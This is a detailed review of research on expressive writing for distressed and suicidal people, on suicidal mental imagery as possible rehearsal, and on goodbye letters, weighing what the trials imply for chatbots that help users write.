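In April 2020, researchers in Belgrade and London tested whether expressive writing could relieve distress during the first wave of COVID-19 (Vukčević Marković, Bjekić and Priebe, 2020, *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress*). They recruited adults through social media and randomised 120 of them. Half were asked to write online for 20 minutes, five times, three days apart. They were told to write whatever came to mind about life during the pandemic, without stopping, rereading or deleting anything. The other half did no writing and relied on friends, family, hotlines or whatever other support was available.

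The researchers used a questionnaire that adds up symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress, so higher scores are worse. They had results for 104 people the day after the last session and for 74 a month later.

| Average score | Before | Day after last session | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distress, writers | 22.0 | 22.5 | 15.6 |
| Total distress, controls | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| Stress, writers | 10.2 | 11.6 | 8.2 |
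| Stress, controls | 8.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The day after the last session, the writers had more total distress (p = .020) and more stress (p < .001) than the controls, after adjustment for starting scores. The writers also reported a harder time getting through the pandemic. The groups did not reliably differ in depression, anxiety, well-being or quality of life, and a month later they did not reliably differ on any outcome.

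The result for total distress is fragile. The writers happened to start about six points higher than the controls, and their average barely changed. The adjustment assumes that a high-scoring group will drift back towards the average, so the lack of change counts against the writing. That is reasonable if the two groups were otherwise alike, but the writers may have been having a harder spring. About 49% of them had jobs involving close contact with people, against 30% of the controls, and 21% had a chronic illness, against 7%.

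A simpler check, calculated from the paper's figures, compares how much each group changed. The difference in total distress is about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in stress is about 2.4 points, or nearly half a standard deviation, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large, so the rise in stress is the more credible finding.

The cause of the extra stress is less clear, because the control group had no task at all. The writers spent five sessions concentrating on the pandemic, so their stress could have come from expressing feelings, paying more attention to the news, or having an extra chore during a difficult fortnight. Participants also filled in the questionnaire the day after a session, so their answers may partly reflect the usual temporary drop in mood after expressive writing.

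The lack of a difference at one month is only mildly reassuring. By then 46 of the 120 people had dropped out, and people upset by the writing might have been less inclined to answer another questionnaire. Dropout was already uneven the day after the last session, when 12 writers and 4 controls were missing, if the groups began with 60 people each.

The main analysis included everyone with results, although the abstract could give the impression that it covered only people who followed the instructions. The researchers then repeated the analysis without 14 people. Seven of them had done too few sessions, and the others had been bereaved during the trial or had extremely high distress scores. Most results stayed the same, but the difference in depression became statistically significant. That change deserves little weight, since removing people partly because of their scores at the end of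 a trial can distort the comparison.

The researchers also reported that writing was particularly counterproductive for men and for people over 30. About 11 people in the writing group (23%) were men. The age finding conflicts with the analysis by Reinhold and colleagues, in which studies with older participants showed larger benefits.

Two-thirds of the writers who answered at one month said that taking part had been good for them, and only 6 of 36 found it time-consuming and difficult. People can evidently value an exercise that has raised their stress, or at least not lowered it, so user satisfaction would not prove that a chatbot's help with writing is safe.

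### Trauma and bereavement

Trials have also found adverse results among people with traumatic histories, though not consistently. One example is the trial with survivors of childhood abuse that Baikie and Wilhelm mention. In Gaza, researchers randomly assigned 139 adolescents to a short group writing programme or a waiting list. Post-traumatic symptoms fell in both groups, but depression rose among the writers. Five months after both groups had done the programme, depression had declined, but there was no longer an untreated group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the programme caused the decline. Bereaved young Afghan refugees in Iran who did the same programme had less grief afterwards.

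In *Further examination of the exposure model* (2005), students with at least moderate post-traumatic symptoms wrote in three sessions about the same trauma, about different traumas or about everyday events. Those who wrote about the same trauma each time reported significant reductions in psychological and physical symptoms. They were seemingly doing what ruminators do, going over one painful event again and again, so repetition alone can't be what causes the harm.

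However, the students' traumas were in the past, and the exposure account would predict that the students improve as the memories become less distressing. People who separated three months ago may still be dealing with lawyers, children and a house to sell, and going over the separation again does not settle those matters.

### Does timing or rumination explain the harm?

Both Sbarra and the Serbian team suspected that writing is risky while an event is still unfolding. The transplant trial by Rini and colleagues found no benefit when patients wrote around the time of treatment, which is compatible with that suspicion. But timing can't fully explain the results of the separation trial, because everyone in it had separated recently, and those who were not brooding did equally well whichever kind of writing they did.

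Expressive writing has also helped people who were still facing a serious problem. *Short- and long-term effects of expressive writing* reports a trial with kidney cancer patients, 46% of whom had advanced disease. A month after writing, the expressive writing group had fewer intrusive thoughts about the cancer than the neutral writing group, with average scores of 5.0 and 7.2. At ten months, the expressive writing group's symptoms interfered less with their lives, but depression never differed between the groups.

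A study by Procaccia and colleagues, which Guasconi and colleagues reviewed, is another counterexample. Health workers wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their depressive and post-traumatic symptoms fell compared with those of controls. These studies differ from the Serbian trial in their participants and instructions, and none of them randomly assigned people to write either during a crisis or after it, so they weaken the timing explanation but don't refute it.

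Other trials that measured rumination cast doubt on it as the explanation. Gortner, Rude and Pennebaker (2006), in *Benefits of expressive writing in lowering rumination and depressive symptoms*, tested students who had been depressed in the past but had few current symptoms. Among those who tended to suppress their emotions, expressive writing led to less depression six months later than control writing did, apparently because it reduced brooding. Yang and Li (2020), in *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment*, cite another trial in which writing reduced depression over the following six months. In that trial, the people who brooded most ended up less depressed than those who brooded little, nearly the reverse of Sbarra's finding.

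Perhaps a habit of brooding spoils the exercise only when the person is in the middle of a loss, not when life is fairly calm. That would reconcile the student trials with the separation trial. But this explanation was devised after the results were in, and the Serbian trial can't test it because the researchers did not measure rumination.

Results for other personal traits are also inconsistent. Gortner's group found a benefit among people who suppress their emotions, but in other studies people who readily express emotion responded better. Directing people towards meaning is not always a mistake, either. Schutte, Searle and colleagues (2012) randomly varied how strongly their writing instructions emphasised meaning, and the stronger emphasis increased positive feelings, though this is a different outcome from relief of distress. Being asked to find meaning in an experience also differs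 from being stuck in a search for it. Still, one trial of separated adults is not enough to conclude that a helper should never ask what an experience means.

An experiment in *The Costs and Benefits of Writing, Talking, and Thinking About Life's Triumphs and Defeats* (Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof, 2006) compared writing about one's worst experience with thinking about it, which roughly tests whether expressive writing is as harmful as rumination. Valtonen reports that the writers' advantage extended to social functioning and physical symptoms, so putting an experience into words evidently has a different effect from dwelling on it.

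In the experiment that compared writing with thinking, the thinking left students worse off, so the writers may have done better partly because they avoided it. The experiment also didn't test people who do both, such as Sbarra's volunteers, who ruminated all day and then wrote for 20 minutes. Sbarra's controls were free to brood for the rest of the day too, but they had to spend those 20 minutes thinking about something else.

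Changing the instructions may make writing safer for ruminators. Yang and Li identified students who brooded a lot and rarely dwelt on anything good. They randomly assigned ten to a five-week writing course and ten to a waiting list, one of whom dropped out. In the first two weekly sessions, students on the course wrote about a miserable experience and then about any good that had come of it, such as how they had coped or what strengths they had discovered. Later they wrote about happy events. Their depression and negative rumination fell and their life satisfaction rose, while students on the waiting list did not change.

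The experimenter, who was training as a counsellor, also gave feedback on the essays and discussed daily homework with each student. Either could account for the improvement, as could the ten students' wish to please someone who had taken an interest in them. The trial also had no group doing ordinary expressive writing, so it can't show that the new instructions prevented a harm the old ones would have caused. Testing that would require three groups of ruminators, one for each kind of writing and a third writing about their day.

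## Writing trials with people who were suicidal

Few researchers have tested writing with people who were suicidal at the time. In the trials reported so far, writing about a trauma did not reduce suicidal thoughts more than the comparison condition did, and it did not reliably increase them. The trials were small, so they are weak evidence about both benefit and harm. The researchers who worked with the people at highest risk also used safeguards that someone alone with a chatbot doesn't have.

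### Students with suicidal thoughts

In *Does Writing About Suicidal Thoughts and Feelings Reduce Them?*, Kovac and Range (2002) screened undergraduates for suicidality and had 121 of them write for 20 minutes on four days over two weeks. They randomly assigned the students to reinterpret traumatic events and emotions, to write and rewrite accounts of them, or, as controls, to write about innocuous topics.

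Rewriting roughly matches the theory that writing helps through exposure, and reinterpreting matches the theory that it helps by forming a story. The three groups did not differ in suicidality or depression among the 98 students who answered questionnaires before and after writing and again six weeks later.

Students in all three groups had fewer automatic negative thoughts by the end of the two weeks, and higher self-regard at the follow-up. Since the controls improved too, these gains can't be attributed to writing about trauma. People who join a trial during a bad spell often feel better a few weeks later whatever they do.

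Kovac and Range concluded that suicidal thoughts may be harder to change through writing than physical health is. Their own trial does not support the part about physical health, since the students reported more visits to the health centre at follow-up. An earlier trial, in which 49 undergraduates wrote about either profound or trivial topics, fits the conclusion better. Those who wrote about profound topics reduced their visits to the health centre, but the groups did not differ in suicidality or mood.

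In another trial, 57 students with traumatic pasts wrote about either their trauma or something trivial. The trauma writers' post-traumatic symptoms got worse at first, but six weeks later were milder than at the start. Despite this temporary worsening, their average level of suicidal ideation was about the same at six weeks as before the writing, as was the other group's. However, the researchers had selected the students for trauma, not for suicidal thoughts.

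Dropout is a bigger worry in trials like these than in most. In the 2002 trial, 23 of the 121 students did not complete all three rounds of questionnaires, and any who became more suicidal because of the writing could be among them.

### People bereaved by suicide

Writing has had somewhat better results with people who have lost someone to suicide. An earlier trial, Kovac and Range's *Writing Projects* (2000), recruited 40 students who had lost a loved one to suicide in the past two years. The students wrote four times over two weeks, either about the death and their emotions or about something trivial, such as their last meal. Six weeks later, those who had written about the death reported less of the grief particular to suicide, which typically includes shame and guilt. The groups did not differ in general grief or in health visits.

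Only 30 of the students (75%) completed the postal follow-up. In a sample that small, one positive result out of three outcomes could be chance. *Does writing about the bereavement lessen grief following sudden, unintentional death?* tested a similar exercise with people bereaved by accident or homicide. Participants' grief eased whichever topic they wrote about. The researchers suggested that writing may be more useful after a suicide than after other sudden deaths. That is plausible, since people may find a suicide harder to talk about, but a benefit in one small trial and none in another doesn't establish that the two kinds of bereavement differ.

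A more recent trial by Treml and colleagues tested a fuller treatment, five weeks of online therapy built around ten writing assignments. The researchers randomly assigned 58 adults bereaved by suicide to the therapy or a waiting list. According to *A rapid review of the evidence for online interventions for bereavement support*, psychologists or other mental health specialists delivered the therapy. Prolonged grief symptoms fell in the therapy group compared with the waiting list, and the improvement was still there a year later. *Grief Intervention in Suicide Loss Survivors through Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* adds that guilt and shame also fell, but depression did not differ at follow-up.

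There is still little research on this group. The review *Grief interventions for people bereaved by suicide* found only seven eligible studies of any kind of intervention, and warned that the positive results for ordinary grief came from methodologically weak studies. The task in the bereavement trials also differs from the one suicidal people face, because a bereaved student writes about a death that has already happened, while a suicidal person may be writing about whether to live.

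### Written exposure therapy on a psychiatric ward

*Written Exposure Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms and Suicide Risk* (Kearns, Straud and colleagues, 2025) reports the most demanding test so far, at an army hospital in Fort Hood, Texas. The hospital had admitted the patients because of suicidal thoughts, a plan or an attempt, and they also had at least moderate post-traumatic symptoms. Service members in this position are at very high risk of suicide after they leave hospital. They usually stay only briefly, so the researchers wanted a treatment short enough to finish on the ward.

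*Written Exposure Therapy for Suicide in a Psychiatric Inpatient Unit* (Tyler, Fina and colleagues, 2022) reported an earlier test of the treatment on four patients. Suicidal ideation and post-traumatic symptoms fell in three of them. The test had no comparison group, so it showed little more than that clinicians could deliver the therapy on an inpatient unit.

In the randomised trial, 47 patients received written exposure therapy and a crisis response plan on top of the ward's usual care, while 48 received usual care alone. The registry entry, as republished by Syfrah (2020), describes five sessions in a private room. In the first, a therapist explained common reactions to trauma and the reasons for the treatment, and the patient then wrote about a trauma for 30 minutes. In every later session, the patient wrote about the same trauma and their deepest emotions about it. Usual care included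 medication, group education, discharge planning and daily contact with staff.

The two groups did not differ reliably on the main outcomes, the presence of suicidal ideation and the severity of post-traumatic symptoms, both rated by clinicians. Self-reported ideation did not differ either. But patients who did the writing reported a larger drop in post-traumatic symptoms, especially in the first month after discharge.

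That gain is hard to interpret. The outcome assessors, who according to the registry entry didn't know which patients had received the treatment, saw no difference. The patients did know, and may have reported improvement partly because they expected it. But expectation should also have affected their answers about suicidal thoughts, and it evidently had little or no effect on them. Perhaps the writing eased the distress that patients noticed most without changing enough symptoms to show up in an interview.

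Kearns and colleagues' abstract gives no figures for adverse events, suicide attempts or rehospitalisation. *Effect of Written Exposure Therapy vs Cognitive Processing Therapy*, which compared the treatment with a longer talking therapy for service members with post-traumatic stress disorder, does report adverse events. In the first five visits, 81 participants (54%) reported 121 of them. Most were injuries, illnesses and other medical problems, and the researchers attributed 36 to the study. The groups reported similar numbers overall, but the written exposure group had more study-related events, and anxiety was the most common complaint. Only one study-related event occurred during follow-up.

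This resembles the temporary drop in mood that follows ordinary expressive writing. But the trial did not recruit people for being suicidal, and a few days of added anxiety may be more dangerous for someone who has just survived a suicide attempt.

### The crisis response plan

A crisis response plan is a short document that a patient and a clinician write together, often on an index card, to help the patient survive a suicidal crisis. It lists the signs that a crisis is starting, things the patient can do alone to get through it, reasons for living, people to contact and professional services to call.

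The patients at Fort Hood completed their plans before they began to write about their trauma. At the start of each later session, the therapist briefly reviewed how they had used their plans since the previous session. The researchers included the plans to manage the risk of trying the therapy with suicidal patients, according to *Decreasing Suicide Risk Among Service Members With Posttraumatic Stress*, a summary from the Military Suicide Research Consortium.

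The plan has better evidence than any of the writing about feelings. In an earlier trial with 97 acutely suicidal soldiers, those who made a plan had fewer suicide attempts and less severe suicidal ideation than those who received the usual treatment, a "contract for safety" in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. The soldiers made their plans with a clinician, so a plan drafted with a chatbot may not help as much.

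This makes the result on the ward somewhat puzzling. If the plan reduces ideation, patients who received both the plan and the writing should have improved more than those who received neither, even if the writing did nothing. The writing may have cancelled out the plan's benefit, but it seems likelier that everyone on the ward was receiving so much other care that a plan added little. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because no group received the plan without the writing.

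### Why "no difference" is not evidence of safety

The ward trial enrolled 95 patients, fewer than planned. MedPath's *Decreasing Suicide Risk Among Service Members With Posttraumatic Stress*, a copy of the registry entry, gives a target of about 140, so that 124 would remain after dropouts. With groups of 47 and 48, the margin of error on a measure such as self-reported suicidal thoughts is roughly 0.4 standard deviations either way, so even a measured difference of zero would not rule out a worthwhile benefit or a worrying harm. The 2002 student trial had about 33 people per group, if the groups were equal, so its margin was wider.

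Suicidal ideation is also an incomplete measure of danger, because in O'Connor and Kirtley's model, thinking about suicide and acting on it have partly different causes. Writing could leave a person's ideation score unchanged but make an attempt less likely, or more likely if some kinds of writing serve as rehearsal. Researchers would have to count attempts to detect either effect, and attempts are too rare for a trial with about 100 people to show a reliable difference unless the effect is very large.

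The researchers did not find that writing caused harm, so these null results are not a reason to stop suicidal patients from writing about trauma. The trials do make a large average effect on suicidal ideation unlikely, at least for people like the participants who receive similar care.

### Two trials still without results

The Fort Hood patients wrote about a trauma, which did not have to be related to their wish to die. Some of the same researchers are now testing a version called Written Exposure Therapy for Suicide Prevention, in which patients write about the suicidal crisis itself. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, the trial aims to enroll 160 service members, veterans and family members at the same hospital. The format of five sessions with 30 minutes of writing in each is familiar, but the therapist asks patients to describe the same crisis every time, in detail and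 with their deepest emotions. The therapist then talks with them about the experience of writing and, at the next session, gives feedback on what they wrote.

The treatment applies the exposure account to the memory of a suicidal crisis instead of a trauma. The researchers will also test whether patients come to feel less disconnected from other people, and whether the structure of the story they tell affects how much they benefit.

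Asking someone to describe in detail how they came close to suicide could be harmful, because there is evidence that vivid images of suicide can act as rehearsal. But these patients are describing a past event that they survived, and a therapist discusses it with them afterwards. If the treatment works, that would suggest that detailed writing about suicide can be therapeutic under those conditions. It would be much weaker evidence about someone who describes an attempt they have not yet made.

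The review *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* argues for nearly the opposite approach, gratitude journals, on the grounds that most therapies are too long for a suicidal crisis and dwell on unpleasant events. Among patients admitted after an attempt, low optimism predicted lasting suicidal ideation better than hopelessness did. This is a reason to try the journals, but the correlation doesn't show that writing about good things raises optimism or makes anyone safer.

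The suicide prevention trial has no results yet. The 2025 paper *Written Exposure Therapy for Suicide Prevention (WET-SP)* describes only its design. TrialX's *Written Exposure Therapy for Suicide Prevention* listed it as still recruiting in May 2026, and Tundra Space's *Written Exposure Therapy for Suicide Prevention (WET-SP)* gives September 2027 as the completion date, more than a year later than first planned. The trial's main outcome will be patients' own answers to four questions about suicidal ideation. The patients will know which treatment they received, so a modest improvement would be open to the same doubt as the self-reported gain in the earlier trial.

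The participants in a planned Korean trial will be more like the people who might turn to a chatbot. Researchers plan to recruit 160 people aged 13 to 24 with a history of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury (Syfrah, 2026). Half will receive only usual care, and the other half will also write for 15 to 20 minutes several times a week for four weeks. The guided exercises cover emotions, relationships and the meaning of difficult experiences. The researchers will measure suicidal ideation after four and eight weeks.

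When they registered the trial in March 2026, recruitment had not begun, and they expected to finish in March 2028. The emphasis on meaning deserves attention when the results come, given what happened to the people searching for meaning in Sbarra's trial. A comparison with usual care also can't show whether any benefit comes from what people write or just from having a regular task. Hooley, Fox and colleagues (2018), in *Novel online daily diary interventions for nonsuicidal self-injury*, used a better comparison for this purpose by giving every group something to write. They assigned 144 people who had recently injured themselves to one of three month-long online diaries, which included expressive writing and ordinary daily journaling.

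### The protections around the writers

In the two hospital trials, the treatment or the ward provided several protections. An ordinary chatbot session has none of these by default, though a company could add some.

| Protection | In the hospital trials | In an ordinary chatbot session |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Staff assess patients before they join, and exclude those with active psychosis | Nobody assesses the person before they start |
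| A set topic | The same trauma or past crisis in every session | The user chooses, and can move from a past event to a planned death |
| Clinical follow-up | A therapist leads the sessions, and ward staff see patients daily | No clinician reads the text or checks on the writer |
| A written safety plan | In the completed trial, patients made one before writing about trauma | Only if the user or the chatbot brings it up |
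| An end point | 30 minutes of writing, five sessions | The user can continue indefinitely |

Reading what patients write can itself protect them. In *A pilot study of twice-weekly group-based written exposure therapy for veterans*, set in a residential programme for substance use, staff checked each written account for signs of suicide risk, reviewed patients' answers to a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts, and met patients individually. They also warned patients early on that their symptoms might get worse during treatment, so that patients would not be surprised if they had a bad evening after a session.

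A chatbot could do part of this faster. It can respond to an alarming sentence while the person is still writing, whereas a clinician might not see it until the session is over. It can also keep to one topic, suggest a safety plan and stop after 30 minutes if its makers design it to. A chatbot can't as easily replace what staff do after they notice the sentence. On a ward, a nurse can sit with the patient, and staff can keep them in hospital for longer. A chatbot can urge the person to call someone, but it usually can't tell whether they did.

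The trials also left out many of the people for whom this matters most. The Fort Hood trial excluded patients with active psychosis, moderate to severe cognitive impairment or extreme agitation. The Korean trial will exclude anyone who needs immediate hospitalisation. The Fort Hood planners estimated about 4,500 admissions a year for suicidal thoughts or attempts, but they enrolled 95 people in three years. The requirement for post-traumatic symptoms explains some of that gap, but those who took part may still have been unusually willing or able to write about a trauma.

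The hospital trials therefore cover people in serious danger with staff around them, and the Korean trial will cover young people in less immediate danger. Kovac and Range's students were living ordinary lives, but they were well enough to complete a series of writing sessions. None of these trials covers someone who is close to an attempt, at home and in contact only with a chatbot. The trials also did not ask participants to write a goodbye letter.

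## Evidence that imagining or planning suicide can act as rehearsal

Many suicidal people picture their own death, and those who picture it often and vividly tend to report more severe suicidal thoughts. Psychologists have proposed that these images act as rehearsal and make an attempt more likely. This is plausible but unproven. Most studies questioned people only once, often after an attempt, so they can't show whether the images came first. The studies also concern mental images, so they are only indirect evidence about writing goodbye letters.

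### How a picture could lead to an act

People who imagine an action become more likely to take it, and Holmes and colleagues applied this finding to suicide. Imagining an event can also make it seem more probable. This may be because people who picture an event notice what stands in its way, according to *Mental images of suicide* (De Rozario, Van Velzen and colleagues, 2021). Mental pictures also arouse more emotion than verbal thoughts with the same content, and people more easily confuse them with real events. In theory, someone who often pictures a suicide attempt may therefore come to see it as likely and familiar, and work out how to overcome the obstacles, without having decided to do it.

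Two theories of suicide explain how imagining or planning it could move a person from thought to action. According to the interpersonal theory, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner set out in 2005, people want to die when they feel that they are a burden and don't belong, but they make a potentially lethal attempt only if they have also acquired the capability for it. Repeated painful or frightening experiences can build this capability by reducing the fear of death and pain and raising tolerance of pain. De Rozario and colleagues suggest that repeatedly picturing one's own death could have the same effect.

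The exposure account of expressive writing relies on the same habituation. If repetition can make a traumatic memory less frightening, it might also make a planned suicide less frightening.

The second theory, O'Connor and Kirtley's integrated motivational–volitional model, counts suicidal images among the factors that turn suicidal thoughts into behaviour. Schmaal, Paulik and colleagues explain in *Rescripting Suicidal Mental Imagery in Young People* (2026) that these images may make suicide come to mind more readily and seem easier to carry out.

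Picturing death may also attract people because it seems to offer a way out. The relief this can bring rewards them for returning to the image. Holmes and colleagues compare this to how people imagine what they crave. The most soothing images should be the most dangerous if comfort is what matters, whereas if habituation matters, people who have many images should be less afraid of death.

### What suicidal people remember picturing

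In the first study of suicide-related mental images, Holmes and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had recovered from being depressed and suicidal. All 15 remembered detailed images from their worst period, and 12 had found their most important image comforting as well as distressing. Ten had pictured themselves planning or preparing an attempt or self-harm, while only six remembered having verbal thoughts about it. People whose images had felt more real also tended to have had more severe suicidal ideation (r = .54).

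One patient had repeatedly pictured an attempt at a particular place, including deciding whether to leave a final message, and had tried to travel there to act on the image. The image and the plan were practically the same, which fits the idea of rehearsal. But the image may have been part of an existing plan rather than its cause.

The participants were recalling a period that had typically ended more than five years earlier, and only four of them had ever attempted suicide. De Rozario and colleagues studied 33 people aged 15 to 25 who were receiving treatment at a clinic in Melbourne and had had suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. All but one had mental images of suicide, and 14 said that the images made them want to act.

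Participants who found their images more distressing had made more suicide attempts, including attempts that they or someone else had stopped (r = .42). Their ratings of verbal thoughts were not linked to the number of attempts. The researchers took this as a sign that images distinguish people who attempt suicide from those who only think about it. But when they compared participants who had made no attempts, one attempt or several, the groups' images did not reliably differ. Only eight people had never made an attempt, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The correlation is also weak evidence, because the researchers tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, and because an attempt can itself leave a person with distressing images.

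A larger and more recent study found images to be much less common. *Suicidal Mental Imagery in Suicide Attempters* (Swavab, Rahman and Uvais, 2026) covered 63 patients at a hospital in Kozhikode, India, who had attempted suicide in the previous six months. Of these, 24 (38.1%) reported images. If that figure is right, most of the patients attempted suicide without picturing it first, so images can't be a necessary step. Swavab and colleagues suggest that some attempts were impulsive. But they relied on a single question from a general interview, whereas Holmes's team explained what a mental image was and asked about nine kinds. Patients often mention images only when an interviewer asks about them specifically, so the newer study may have missed many.

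Of the 24 patients with images, 14 had attempted suicide before, compared with 9 of the 39 without. The patients with images were also more depressed on average and scored higher for suicidality. The suicidality result is partly circular, because the suicidality scale included the question about images. The differences in depression and earlier attempts aren't circular, but they could simply mean that people who are more unwell have more images.

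The main review of this research is Lawrence, Balkind and colleagues (2023), *Mental imagery of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury*, which covers 23 articles. From pooled results, the reviewers estimated that about 74% of people in clinical samples have mental images of suicide. They found preliminary evidence that people with such images are more likely to engage in suicidal behaviour. The review's search ended in December 2022, so it doesn't include newer studies, although a later paper describes it as covering studies from 1998 to 2024.

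### Whether images help turn thoughts into attempts

Mental images of suicide are so common among suicidal people that they do little to predict who will make an attempt. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* reports that only about a third of people who think about suicide go on to attempt it. A better test is whether people with these images are more likely to have attempted suicide than people with otherwise similar suicidal thoughts.

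Some surveys suggest that people who have mental images of suicide are more likely to act on suicidal thoughts. Maynard, Gregory and colleagues, in *The role of suicidal mental imagery and experiential avoidance in suicidality*, cite a study of undergraduates in which those who had such images were more likely to have made a suicide plan or an attempt, even after the researchers accounted for verbal thoughts. *Testing the Integrated Motivational-Volitional Model of suicidal behavior*, a study of young people in Denmark, found that the link between suicidal ideation and self-harm was stronger in those who had images.

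The same studies offer less support for habituation as the reason. In the Danish study, neither fearlessness about death nor a high tolerance for pain reliably strengthened the link between ideation and self-harm. Holaday and Brausch (2015), in *Suicidal imagery, history of suicidality, and acquired capability in young adults*, expected acquired capability to explain the link between imagery and suicidal behaviour. Among their 237 students, those with more frequent and vivid images were more suicidal, but acquired capability was unrelated to both imagery and suicidality. Students may have too little experience of serious attempts to be a good test of Joiner's theory. Even without habituation, images could increase risk, for example by making an attempt seem easier or more appealing.

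Maynard and colleagues' own survey of 197 students separated images that people call up deliberately from images that intrude. Deliberate imagery explained more of the differences in suicidality. Composing a letter is also deliberate, but the finding may be only weak evidence against helping with one, because the questions about deliberate imagery included whether students had imagined the easiest way for them to die. That is close to planning, so we would expect the answers to be related to suicidality.

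Deliberate images may have the opposite effect in some people. *Mental images, entrapment and affect in young adults* cites research in which people who injured themselves without wanting to die seemed to deliberately call up images as a substitute for the injury. The accounts were retrospective, and what substitutes for self-injury might not substitute for suicide.

A few studies have followed people over time. In one, cited by De Rozario and colleagues, images predicted a later worsening of suicidal ideation. In others, cited by Schmaal's team, images predicted urges to self-harm and acting on those urges. These studies show that images can come first, but a person whose condition is deteriorating might develop images early and become more suicidal later even if the images have no effect.

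Only an experiment could settle the question, and researchers can't ethically give people images of suicide to see whether they attempt it. They have, however, briefly induced images of self-harm and measured the immediate reaction. According to Lawrence and colleagues, people's emotional and physiological arousal falls. This fits the comfort explanation, since an image that calms someone gives them a reason to return to it.

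In Carey, Keogh and Doyle (2026), *First-Hand Accounts of Suicidal Mental Imagery*, 15 adults in Ireland described their suicidal images and regarded the comforting ones as more dangerous than the distressing ones. *The Suicidal Intrusions Attributes Scale (SINAS)* likewise suggests that the sense of relief may drive people to act. Comfort can't be the whole explanation, because very few of De Rozario's young participants found their images comforting, yet 14 wanted to act on them. Even so, feeling calmer after describing a planned death to a chatbot is not good evidence that someone is safer.

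### Images that hold people back

Some images of suicide make people less likely to attempt it. For *The Meaning of Mental Imagery in Acute Suicidal Episodes* (2023), Nilsson, Waern and colleagues interviewed eight Swedish psychiatric patients about times when they had been acutely suicidal. All eight had attempted suicide at some point. The researchers spent 8 to 14 hours with each patient, reconstructing what had happened and what the patient had pictured at each stage. Seven of the eight described both images that had drawn them towards suicide and images that had held them back.

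Images with similar content could have different effects. Several participants had pictured an attempt in detail. For some, this made suicide look like the solution and brought a sense of calm. For others, the details were frightening or gave them reasons not to go ahead. The images that deterred people tended to be more concrete. One participant stopped an attempt after suddenly becoming aware of their cats and realising they had something to live for.

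Pleasant images could also do harm. One participant pictured living with someone else in a house with a garden, and felt sad because that life seemed so remote. The researchers classed this among the images that brought people closer to suicide. The participant thought a more realistic version, set in an allotment they already shared with friends, would help. This is a reason to be cautious about asking an acutely suicidal person to do the "best possible self" exercise, which researchers have tested mainly with people who are well.

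The study had eight participants recalling past crises, so it can't show how common each kind of image is. *Self‐harm‐related mental imagery* gives a rough idea for self-harm more broadly. In that study, 45 young people referred to mental health services reported what their most significant images had made them think. Nineteen thought they should harm themselves, and four thought they shouldn't. Images that deter people may therefore be less common, although a group referred for help probably includes few people whom such images deterred early.

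Most of Carey's participants said they had experienced suicidal images ever since they first became suicidal, often many years earlier. All were out of the acute phase when they took part. A person can evidently picture suicide many times without dying by it, so if each repetition adds to the risk, it must usually add very little, or other things must offset it.

### Why asking about suicide is different

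Trials have not found that asking people about suicide gives them the idea. This doesn't contradict the theory that imagining suicide can act as rehearsal, because a person can say whether they have suicidal thoughts without picturing an attempt. They are also answering someone who can respond, whereas the images that worry researchers are vivid, repeated and often private.

Asking someone to describe an image in detail comes closer to rehearsal. When one of Holmes's participants described an image of their own funeral, they began to relive it in the interview. As a precaution, the researchers had recruited only people who had recovered and had recently learned ways of coping with distress, and a psychologist talked to participants about using those skills if the distress returned. In Carey's study, one of the 16 people who qualified withdrew because they worried that talking about their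 images might affect their mental health.

Not asking about suicidal images also has drawbacks. Carey's participants had used mental health services regularly, yet they reported that nobody had ever asked them about such images. In another study, which De Rozario and colleagues cite, fewer than a quarter of 40 patients had discussed their suicidal images with their counsellor. A clinician who doesn't know about an image can't find out whether it attracts the patient or frightens them. The evidence therefore supports asking people whether they are suicidal and what they picture, but not helping them make the picture more detailed.

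### Treating the images

Therapists sometimes ask suicidal patients to picture their own death as part of a treatment called imagery rescripting. The patient calls up a distressing image and describes it, then works out a different course of events with the therapist and rehearses it vividly. The new version has to address the need behind the original image, such as safety or connection with other people, and not just be happier.

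Schmaal and colleagues tested the treatment on people aged 16 to 25 who had major depression and had recently been suicidal. Each had an introductory session and then one or two rescripting sessions with their own psychologist, who assessed their suicide risk at the start of every session. Eleven people completed the treatment. Within a week of finishing, nine had less severe suicidal ideation and none had more severe ideation. The images also became less frequent, falling from an average of 7.5 to 4.3 on a nine-point scale.

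Without a control group, these results don't show that the treatment works. They also leave some doubt about its safety. Nobody said they felt less safe after the sessions, but two of the eleven participants said the sessions had somewhat increased their suicidal feelings, and one felt somewhat more likely to act on the image.

There were also two serious adverse events, involving a suicide attempt and preparations for self-harm. One happened four days after a participant's first rescripting session and the other 31 days after a participant's last. The investigators judged both unrelated to the treatment because they fitted the participants' histories. That may be right, but a risky exercise would also be most likely to harm people with such histories. The trial had no control group, so its results can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

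Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of a different treatment, which Schmaal and colleagues summarise. Adults with depressive symptoms focused on a suicidal image while doing an eye-movement task, which was meant to weaken the image's emotional force. Adding this exercise to usual treatment reduced the severity of the images (d = 0.60) and suicidal ideation (d = 0.42) more than usual treatment alone. If weakening the images reduced the ideation, then the images help to keep suicidal thoughts going. However, the extra attention from a therapist could also have contributed, and Schmaal and colleagues give no result for suicide attempts.

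Neither treatment is evidence against the rehearsal theory, and rescripting relies on a similar idea. Therapists have the patient rehearse the new ending because they expect that picturing a safe outcome will make it easier to reach. The effect seems to depend on how the imagined scene ends and what the person does with it, so a helper who assists with a vivid account of an attempt and stops there has provided only the first half of the treatment.

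Choosing the right image was difficult even for trained psychologists. The researchers wanted to change only images that pushed people towards suicide, since changing a protective one could do harm. They excluded two of the 15 recruits after an interview showed that their images were protective. Another participant's image passed the screening, but after two attempts at rescripting it turned out to have a personal meaning the participant found helpful, and the treatment was stopped.

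### Goodbye letters

The CDC and the Columbia scale both class writing a goodbye letter as a preparatory act. On the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation, a questionnaire that Holmes's team used, a person scores zero if they have not written or thought about writing a letter, one if they have thought about it or started one, and two if they have finished it. Helping someone finish a letter they have started therefore raises their score on this item by one point.

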